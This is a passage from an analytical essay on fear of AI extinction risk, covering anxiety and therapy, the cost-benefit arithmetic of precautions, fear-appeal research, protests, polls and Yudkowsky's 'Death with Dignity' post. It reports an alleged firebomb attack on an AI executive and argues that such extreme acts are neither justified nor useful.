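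Therapists' impressions can't show whether fear of AI has made more people anxious. After a month of news about extinction, people who would have been anxious anyway may have started talking about AI. One critic of the AI safety movement thinks much of the movement's fear arose this way.

### Whether the terror came first

Michael Smith, who writes under the name Valentine, co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on clear thinking. He spent about a decade trying to save the world. He says he realised in 2020 that he had been using fear of the world ending "like an addictive drug", and he argues in a 2022 LessWrong essay that others are doing the same.

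Valentine's theory starts with a painful feeling that has nothing to do with AI and that the person finds intolerable. Thinking about the end of the world distracts them from it and seems to justify their terror. The relief doesn't last, because the original pain is still there, so they return to the thoughts as an alcoholic returns to drink. Other people with the same habit agree that terror is the right response, which makes it harder to notice where the feeling came from. Valentine claims that many people on LessWrong aren't really responding to AI risk, though he stresses that he isn't denying the risk itself.

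His rule for spotting the problem is that if your body is preparing for an emergency, but your survival doesn't depend on what you do in the next few minutes, you aren't seeing reality accurately. A reader objected with the example of someone locked in a room who will die of thirst in a few days. The door has a five-digit lock, and trying every combination at one a second would take about 28 hours. No single minute decides whether the prisoner lives, but the danger is real and the prisoner should hurry. Another reader answered that a pounding heart doesn't help anyone work through combinations. That is true, but it shows only that panic is useless to the prisoner. The prisoner is still clearly panicking about the room, not about some older pain.

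Valentine later added that arguments for doom, however good, can't show whether people are responding to a real danger or projecting their own terror onto the world. One critic replied that these aren't alternatives, since people can be terrified or calm whether AI is deadly or harmless. If terror has distorted people's judgement of the arguments, they should give the arguments less weight and stay closer to the estimate of the risk they would have made without them, which needn't be low.

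The opposite causal order is simpler: people hear an argument, find it convincing and become afraid. The two theories make different predictions.

| What to measure | If the terror came first | If the belief came first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mood before hearing about AI risk | Already worse than other people's | Much like other people's |
| Mood after giving up the belief | Still bad, perhaps with a new danger to worry about | Better |
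| p(doom) after successful treatment for anxiety | Lower | About the same |

A reader suggested to Valentine that researchers could track people's mood with a standard questionnaire, or their heart rate with their smartwatches, as they become convinced of the danger or change their minds. Valentine liked the idea but said he was poorly suited to running such a study.

The personal accounts mostly support the second theory. Meindertsma believed in the danger for years without being afraid, and the 24-year-old researcher got over the fear but kept the belief. Several of Valentine's readers said they thought AI was likely to kill everyone but had never felt the terror he describes. One reader did recognise the description and thought Valentine's advice would once have done them a lot of good, but still considered AI a real threat to everyone's life after dropping the habit.

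A weaker version of Valentine's theory is more plausible. People who were already troubled may find AI risk more frightening than others do and think about it more obsessively, even if they would have believed in it anyway. Greenberg, for example, says he has always been a worrier and doesn't expect that to change. The 24-year-old also reports a naturally low threshold for fear. Another of Valentine's readers said that ideas from the community had worsened their severe distress but hadn't caused it.

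Anxiety could also explain why some people believe in AI risk without explaining why most believers do, and experiments in which fear raised estimates of risk make this plausible. Suppose that a fifth of people are anxious by temperament, and that 30% of them accept the argument for AI risk, compared with 15% of everyone else. Anxious people would then make up a third of believers, but if they accepted the argument only as often as everyone else, the number of believers would fall by just a sixth. A visitor to the believers' meetings might well see so many anxious people and conclude that anxiety was behind the whole movement.

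Valentine's 2025 essay *Consider chilling out in 2028* suggested that people should seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the world in 2028 still felt basically as it did when he was writing. One reader replied that most people they knew who expected powerful AI soon thought it was most likely to arrive between 2032 and 2037. People with that forecast would have little reason to reconsider it after an uneventful 2028.

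The condition may not be met. SmarterArticles reports that Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for AI companies to pace their progress, and that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed him, which would have been hard to imagine when Valentine wrote. If 2028 is quiet and people remain just as afraid, that would fit Valentine's theory, but it would also fit a sincere belief that the danger lies in the 2030s.

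### Fear of nuclear war

One commenter on Mahajan's essay pointed out that people who lived through the 1960s to the 1980s also feared for their lives every day, because of the threat of nuclear war. The commenter regarded the Cuban missile crisis as a trial run. Nuclear weapons already existed, whereas nobody has built superintelligence yet. Relatives can therefore dismiss the danger more easily than they could have dismissed the missiles, which may be one reason why people who fear AI so often describe feeling alone.

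One of Valentine's readers had "doomsday worries" about nuclear war and environmental collapse in their teens and twenties, long before AI seemed a serious threat. Over a decade or two, this reader came to see that the anxiety stemmed from not wanting to die. This case fits Valentine's theory better than Meindertsma's case does, because the reader had the same fear about more than one catastrophe. However, not wanting to die is also a good reason to fear nuclear war.

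A study that followed people from the Cold War to the present could properly test whether terror attaches to whatever danger is in the news. If it does, those who were most afraid of nuclear war should now be among those most afraid of AI, and they shouldn't have become much calmer when the Cold War ended. If the danger itself caused their fear, many should have felt better in the 1990s.

People weren't necessarily wrong to fear nuclear war just because none happened. A 1% risk each year would have been alarming, but it would still have left a 67% chance of 40 years without a war.

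### When checking the evidence doesn't help

Cognitive behavioural therapists often ask anxious people to examine the evidence for a worry. Someone who fears that a friend no longer likes them because a text went unanswered may feel better after listing the reasons for and against. Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that this is "really unhelpful" for people who fear extinction, because most of them have already thought hard about the evidence and decided that the danger is real. The exercise works when a closer look shows that a worry is exaggerated. But experts disagree about AI risk, and neither the therapist nor the client can settle the dispute. Like Bella, the client may conclude that the therapist doesn't believe them.

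Advice for the general public often still includes challenging negative thoughts, which KIRO 7 lists among the strategies therapists suggest for AI anxiety. This could help with the thoughts that surround a client's estimate of AI risk. A client who puts the risk of dying from AI at 20% but feels certain of dying young is more pessimistic than their own estimate justifies. A client who feels that taking a day off will doom humanity can also examine that idea without arguing about p(doom).

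Greenberg pays more attention to what people do about their fear. A friend of his is terrified of flying, though flying regularly should have made him less afraid. The friend constantly checks the weather forecast and flies only when it is perfect, so he learns only that flying is safe for people who check. Greenberg thinks constantly checking AI news keeps fear going in a similar way. He estimates that at least 97% of the time, checking only reminds people of a danger they already knew about.

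Rodriguez pointed out that the comparison is imperfect because flying is safe and AI may not be. She answered that reading every update doesn't make anyone safer either. People whose work depends on the news need some of it, so Greenberg suggests they choose a few trusted sources and ignore the rest. He subscribes to a service that sends him one general news story a day. He also recommends replacing scrolling with something restful, such as a walk or a call with a friend, because people who replace it with more work still haven't rested.

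Guilt about resting needs a different response. One person in Greenberg's survey explained that no amount of work ever feels like enough, because the need for help is practically unlimited. Greenberg compares such people to athletes. Even an athlete who cared only about winning would need rest, because training at full effort all the time would lead to injury. He suggests trying other motivations, such as curiosity or working with friends, on small tasks first, since people who have always relied on guilt to motivate themselves may be afraid to give it up.

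Some therapies avoid the question of how likely the danger is, so clients don't have to believe that AI is safe. Edgington and Nelson recommend acceptance and commitment therapy, in which people learn to live with painful thoughts without fighting them and to act on what they value. They also suggest narrative therapy, which helps people tell their own story without reducing themselves to a comparison with machines. Ivanov draws on existentialist philosophy, noting that people knew they would die long before they worried about AI and still found meaning in their lives. Edgington and Nelson give no trial results for people who are afraid of AI.

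Their advice to teach teenagers about AI's limitations is riskier, because the limitations keep changing. Within one semester, Mahajan watched Claude go from not understanding a homework set to solving it easily. A teenager who takes comfort from what AI can't do may lose that comfort when the next model comes out.

Therapy in which nobody argues with clients about AI could also help test Valentine's theory. Clients could state their p(doom) before and after treatment, and people on a waiting list could do the same over the same months, so that news about AI affected both groups equally. If the treated group became calmer and its estimates fell well below the waiting group's, fear had probably been keeping its members' estimates high.

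## When fear should lead to action, and what frightened people do

Therapy can make someone calmer without changing their estimate of AI risk. Whether they should act on the risk is a separate question, because a person can be sure of a danger but have no useful way to respond, or have good reason to take precautions against a danger they think is unlikely.

### How likely a danger has to be

Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* if it worked. Let *p* be the probability of the danger and *e* the precaution's efficacy. On average the precaution saves *p × e × L*, so it is worth taking if

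*p > C/(eL)*

Suppose a precaution costs 1 and the disaster it is meant to prevent would cause a loss of 100. If the precaution always works, it is worth taking whenever the danger is more than 1% likely. If it works one time in ten, the danger has to be more than 10% likely. If it works one time in 10,000, the danger would have to be more than 10,000% likely, so the precaution isn't worth taking even against a certain disaster.

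An action's efficacy can therefore matter more than p(doom). With the same cost and loss, an AI company that puts the chance of a serious accident at 3% should pay for a safeguard that works half the time, because the threshold is 2%. A company that puts the chance at 30% should pay for it too, so the two can agree on the safeguard even though they disagree about the risk. Two people with the same p(doom) can also disagree about joining a protest if one thinks protests achieve nothing.

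Some precautions make matters worse. If a pause in AI development moved the work to less careful countries, it would increase the risk, and people with a higher p(doom) would have a stronger reason to oppose it. So even a very frightened person has to work out what a pause would do before supporting one.

### False alarms

Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, uses nearly the same formula to explain why people so often feel anxious when nothing is wrong. A smoke detector that goes off when someone burns toast is annoying, but one that stays silent during a fire is far worse. Nesse, a psychiatrist, thinks natural selection made anxiety, pain and coughing oversensitive for the same reason.

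He imagines someone who hears a noise that might be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories, and an attack would do harm equivalent to losing 10,000. If running always prevents the attack, it is worth doing whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. For noises just above this threshold, running is the right choice every time, even though there will be no lion about 99 times out of 100.

So a person whose fear turns out to be groundless didn't necessarily judge badly. If AI never causes a catastrophe, people who took effective precautions that carried little burden may still have been right to take them. But the principle only justifies running, and the runner should still think the noise was probably the wind rather than a lion. Someone who raises their p(doom) to be on the safe side counts the stakes twice, because the formula already includes them in *L*.

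The example also assumes that running works. If it saved the runner only one time in 200, the threshold would be 200%, so running would be pointless even with a lion in plain view. People can flee from many of the dangers that fear evolved to deal with, but fleeing would do little good against a superintelligence that set out to kill everyone.

Nesse adds that better information allows fewer false alarms without reducing safety. For AI, this is an argument for tests that separate dangerous systems from safe ones. A company that can't tell them apart must either ignore some real warnings or halt a lot of harmless work.

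### Whether stakes change what people know

High stakes affect what people should do, and some philosophers think they also affect what people know. In *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005), Jason Stanley discusses a woman who passes her bank on a Friday and sees a long queue. She was there on a Saturday two weeks ago, so she expects it to be open tomorrow. If nothing depends on when she pays in her cheque, she seems to know the bank will be open. But if she needs the money in her account by Monday to pay an important bill, it seems she doesn't know and ought to check. Her evidence is the same in both cases, so Stanley concludes that knowledge depends partly on how bad it would be to be wrong.

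Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath reach a similar view in *Knowledge in an Uncertain World* (2009). They argue that if you know something, you can rely on it when you decide what to do. The woman with the bill can't rely on the bank being open, so she doesn't know that it will be open.

Critics reply that she may know it and still ought to check. Knowledge doesn't require complete certainty, and a small chance of error matters more when an error would have serious consequences. They also find it odd that, on Stanley's view, the woman could come to know the bank's opening hours by ceasing to care about her bill, without learning anything about the bank. Jennifer Nagel offers a psychological explanation of the example. People with a lot at stake usually want more evidence before they make up their minds, so the woman may lack knowledge simply because she isn't yet sure.

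Experiments on how people use the word "know" have given mixed results. In *Knowledge, Experiments and Practical Interests* (2012), Ángel Pinillos asked people how many times a student would have to proofread an essay before knowing that it had no typos. They gave a higher number when a lot depended on the essay. But when David Rose and a large international team tested a version of the bank story in more than a dozen countries, the stakes made practically no difference to whether people said the character knew (*Nothing at Stake in Knowledge*, 2019).

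Suppose an engineer who could delay the launch of a new AI system has good evidence that it is safe. Stanley could say that she doesn't know it is safe, because a mistake might kill everyone. His critics could say that she does know. Both would still advise her to run more tests. More strangely, Fantl and McGrath's view implies that a neighbour who has seen the same evidence but has no say in the launch may know that the system is safe when the engineer doesn't, because nothing the neighbour can do depends on the answer.

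None of these philosophers has to claim that higher stakes make a disaster more likely. "We don't know that it's safe" can be a good reason to delay a launch even when the speaker thinks an accident is very unlikely.

### What frightening messages do

Most of the evidence on whether warnings change behaviour comes from health campaigns. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined studies of 248 groups, with more than 27,000 people in total. The studies compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none. On average, the frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, so the average person who saw one was more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group.

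Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, looked only at intentions and behaviour, not attitudes. They also separated reassurance that the recommended action works from reassurance that the audience can do it, two kinds that earlier reviews had often combined.

| Feature of the message | Effect with it | Effect without it | Review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
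| Either kind of reassurance | 0.43 | 0.21 | Tannenbaum and colleagues |
| Asks for a single action, such as a vaccination, instead of a repeated one | 0.43 | 0.21 | Tannenbaum and colleagues |
| Reassurance that the action works | 0.35 | 0.18 | Bigsby and Albarracín |
| Reassurance that people can do it | 0.29 | 0.31 | Bigsby and Albarracín |

Messages telling people that the action works were associated with about twice the effect, while telling people that they could do it made no difference. This fits the action threshold, since people have no reason to take an action that doesn't work, even if they are able to. However, the messages also differed in other ways, and only one of the studies varied the two kinds of reassurance separately.

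Warnings about AI are at a disadvantage here because nobody can truthfully tell people that writing to a politician will protect them from superintelligence, whereas a health campaign can truthfully say that a vaccine will protect them. The closest topics in these reviews are probably the environment and society, where one person's action also changes very little. For those topics, Bigsby and Albarracín found an average effect of only 0.06. Tannenbaum and colleagues found 0.24, but the margin of error was wide and the figure includes attitudes, which may be easier to change.

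Even in health research, few studies measure what people do after seeing a frightening message. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles, only one of which measured behaviour. In that study, people saw a flipchart about tetanus with or without a frightening message, and the message made no difference to how many were vaccinated.

Campaigners probably gain little by making a warning as terrifying as possible. In the 21 comparisons that tested this, very frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones. Tannenbaum and colleagues also found no circumstances in which frightening messages reliably backfired. They tested several predictions from terror management theory about messages that mention death, and the results supported none of them. But only 71 of the 248 groups reported how afraid they felt, so the review is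 about frightening messages more than about fear itself. It is weak evidence about someone who has been afraid of AI for years.

### What frightened people have done

Some people have changed their lives because of AI risk. A student who left MIT told Forbes in 2025 that she worried AI might kill her before she could graduate. She went to work for the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Nate Soares told The Atlantic the same year that he doesn't save for retirement because he doesn't expect the world to be around.

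The risk of dying young is a weaker reason to leave university than it may seem. Suppose two more years of study would be a sacrifice of 2 units for a student, and the degree would be worth 10 units if the student lived to use it. Staying is then the better choice unless the chance of dying first is above 80%. Leaving for a job that might reduce the risk is different, because the job's value depends on whether the work would help. A year's leave is a smaller sacrifice than dropping out for good, so a lower estimate of the risk can justify it. Soares' decision not to save also makes sense only if the estimated risk is very high, since ordinary savings still give a reasonable return at a 50% risk.

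Luisa Rodriguez told 80,000 Hours listeners that some people who work on these dangers have to decide whether to put off having children or not have them at all, because the next few years might be the most important of their careers. That reason is also a judgement about how much good their work can do, and someone could make it without being afraid for the child.

According to SmarterArticles, Jacob Coxon told the BBC that some of his former colleagues were making contingency plans and had looked at rural property. A house in the country might help during riots or a long power cut, but it would give almost no protection against an AI that kills everyone. They may be worried about smaller disasters, or they may be responding to a new danger with the old instinct to run.

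Others have protested. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet did the same outside Google DeepMind's in London. Trazzi wanted DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would stop releasing more advanced models if its competitors also stopped. The strikers ended their fasts without getting what they asked for. A year later Hassabis endorsed Dario Amodei's call to pace AI progress, but this followed a week of public alarm over Coxon's resignation, and nothing shows that the strike influenced him.

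In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that a 20-year-old man from Texas faces state and federal charges, including attempted murder. Prosecutors allege that he had written about his opposition to AI companies, carried a list of AI executives' names and addresses, and threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and kill everyone inside. He pleaded not guilty, and his lawyer said he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time.

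He may not have acted alone. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a search for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout. In July 2026 the case had not reached its preliminary hearing, so these were still allegations. Even if they are all true, they show hostility to AI companies, which people can feel for many reasons besides fear of extinction.

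### Why most people carry on as before

Such cases are rare, but the belief that AI will destroy humanity appears to be common. In an October survey by Yahoo/YouGov (2025), 53% of American adults thought this likely, and 20% called it "very likely". Respondents were judging a list of predictions that might come true "at some point in the future".

Other answers in the same survey suggest that many people held this belief loosely. About 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. These add up to 124%, so at least 24% of people must have called both predictions likely, though the two are hard to reconcile. The list also had no "not sure" option, unlike most of the survey's other questions about AI, so people with no opinion had to choose a side.

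Only 32% expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on their own lives, so at least 21% thought AI was likely to destroy humanity but didn't expect it to be mostly bad for them. Some of these people may have been thinking of a disaster long after their deaths, since the question gave no date. Someone who expects the disaster in 200 years has no reason to stop saving or leave university. But people can't all have thought hard about their answers, because only 47% expected a mostly negative effect on humanity. At least about 6% must have thought AI would probably destroy humanity without calling its effect on humanity mostly negative.

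How alarmed people say they are also depends on the question. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41% of respondents were concerned that a technology would end the human race. When an earlier poll asked people to name the most likely cause of human extinction, an estimated 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war.

SmarterArticles argues that there is a large gap between what Americans believe about AI risk and what they do about it. It cites a POLITICO poll from September 2026, taken just after Coxon resigned, in which 63% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity. It contrasts such figures with the largest protest yet held specifically about AI safety, a march of about 300 people through London in February 2026.

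The contrast is real but smaller than it looks. SmarterArticles treats the 63% as a rise from 53%, but the two polls asked different questions, and 26% of people in the second chose only "moderate". The march took place in another country, a little over six months before Coxon's warning. SmarterArticles also notes that a Gallup survey of 16 worries did not include AI, but the pollsters chose the list, so the omission doesn't show how worried people were about AI.

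People who sincerely expect a catastrophe may still have little selfish reason to march, since one marcher can do almost nothing to prevent it. This can't fully explain why they stay home, because people vote and march for many causes in which one person makes almost no difference. PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk* offers other explanations. People don't feel that 8 billion deaths are much worse than a few thousand, they push thoughts of their own death away, and they feel as powerless as someone with a fatal cancer. They also copy those around them, so when friends and colleagues carry on as normal, they do too. This copying seems to best explain why AI differs from other causes, since someone who cares about a popular cause probably knows people who campaign for it, but few people know anyone who has marched about AI.

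PauseAI, a campaign group, has an interest in thinking that the public agrees with it and only needs to overcome a mental block. The polls suggest that many people don't yet hold a firm belief for such a block to suppress. PauseAI also tells readers that letters, protests and donations "have a real impact". This kind of reassurance seems to make frightening messages more effective, but the group gives no evidence for the claim.

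### "Death with Dignity"

People who are convinced of the danger find low efficacy hardest to accept. In April 2022 Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that his research institute had adopted a new strategy, "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity would not learn to control superintelligence in time and that its chance of survival was close to zero. The post appeared on April Fools' Day, so some readers were unsure how seriously to take it, and one needed a long time to decide whether these were his real views.

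Yudkowsky proposed that, instead of giving up, people measure their efforts by how much they improve humanity's odds of survival. Each doubling of the odds earns one unit of dignity, so raising them from 1:1,000 to 2:1,000 earns as much as raising them from 1:2 to 1:1, even though the first adds about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of survival and the second about 17.

This scale changes how the work feels, but not which project a person should choose. Someone who expects humanity to die can still take satisfaction in a small improvement, instead of seeing everything short of success as failure. The choice of project stays the same because two projects available at the same time start from the same odds, so whichever earns more dignity also does more for the chance of survival.

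The post also warned against desperate measures. When everyone's life is at stake, the action threshold can seem to permit almost anything. A one-in-a-million chance of saving 8 billion people is worth 8,000 lives on average, so a frightened person might conclude that killing a few people would be justified. Yudkowsky replied that no extreme and unethical act would save the world. An attack on one company's chief executive, for instance, would leave the company and its rivals still building AI and could discredit peaceful campaigners, so it would probably reduce the chance of saving the world. Many people would add that murder is wrong regardless of the calculation.

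Readers reacted to Yudkowsky's post in opposite ways. One was dismayed by its popularity and didn't expect it to make anyone happier or more productive. Another decided that the experts had no workable plan and that everyone should try to find one. This reader set aside four days to see whether they could make any progress. A third also resolved to help, and was rather pleased at the chance to save the world. Others praised Yudkowsky's candour but expected the post to demoralise some readers or harm them psychologically.

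The readers probably drew different conclusions about whether they could help. If experienced researchers are failing, a newcomer may think that their own efforts are hopeless, or that the field badly needs new ideas and even a beginner could matter. People with the same p(doom) could have either reaction. The comments don't show which was more common, since people who felt crushed may not have commented, and people who promised to help may not have done so.

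### Working in a constant emergency

Therapists told Rodriguez that people who work on extinction risks can slip into a permanent, low-level state of emergency, in which they check the news compulsively and feel they can't slow down. Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that this state prepares the body for drastic action, but that it is unhealthy if it never ends and can upset digestion.

In Nesse's lion example, fleeing a false alarm burns 100 calories, while an attack does harm equivalent to 10,000, so running from a hundred harmless noises does as much harm as one attack. The smoke-detector principle therefore supports brief, low-energy alarms against dangers that running can avert, but not an alarm that goes off all day and prompts no useful action.

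Rodriguez asked whether a danger this large might deserve even more worry than people give it. Greenberg responded by asking what the worry does for them. He thinks constant strain makes people work worse, but his only evidence is a comparison with athletes and a survey in which about half the respondents said psychological difficulties made them noticeably less effective. The experiments in which very large rewards worsened performance also support his view, but those tasks lasted minutes rather than years.

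Overwork may make sense if the crucial period is short. Suppose one researcher works 60 hours a week for a year, burns out and can't work for the next six months. A colleague works 40 hours a week throughout. After 18 months both have worked 3,120 hours. The first researcher is ahead until then, so overwork is worthwhile if the most important decisions come early, but not if recovery takes longer than six months or exhausted people do poorer work. Someone who thinks superintelligence could arrive at any time in the next 15 years therefore has a weak case for working as if it will arrive this year.

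Some overwork has little to do with the danger. Rodriguez had believed she pushed herself purely to do more good, but on reflection she admitted she also wanted her colleagues and manager to admire her. Greenberg thinks people in communities that prize hard work can end up competing over who suffers most for the cause. Someone in such a community has a position stake in looking exhausted, and may keep working late after the extra hours have stopped reducing the risk.
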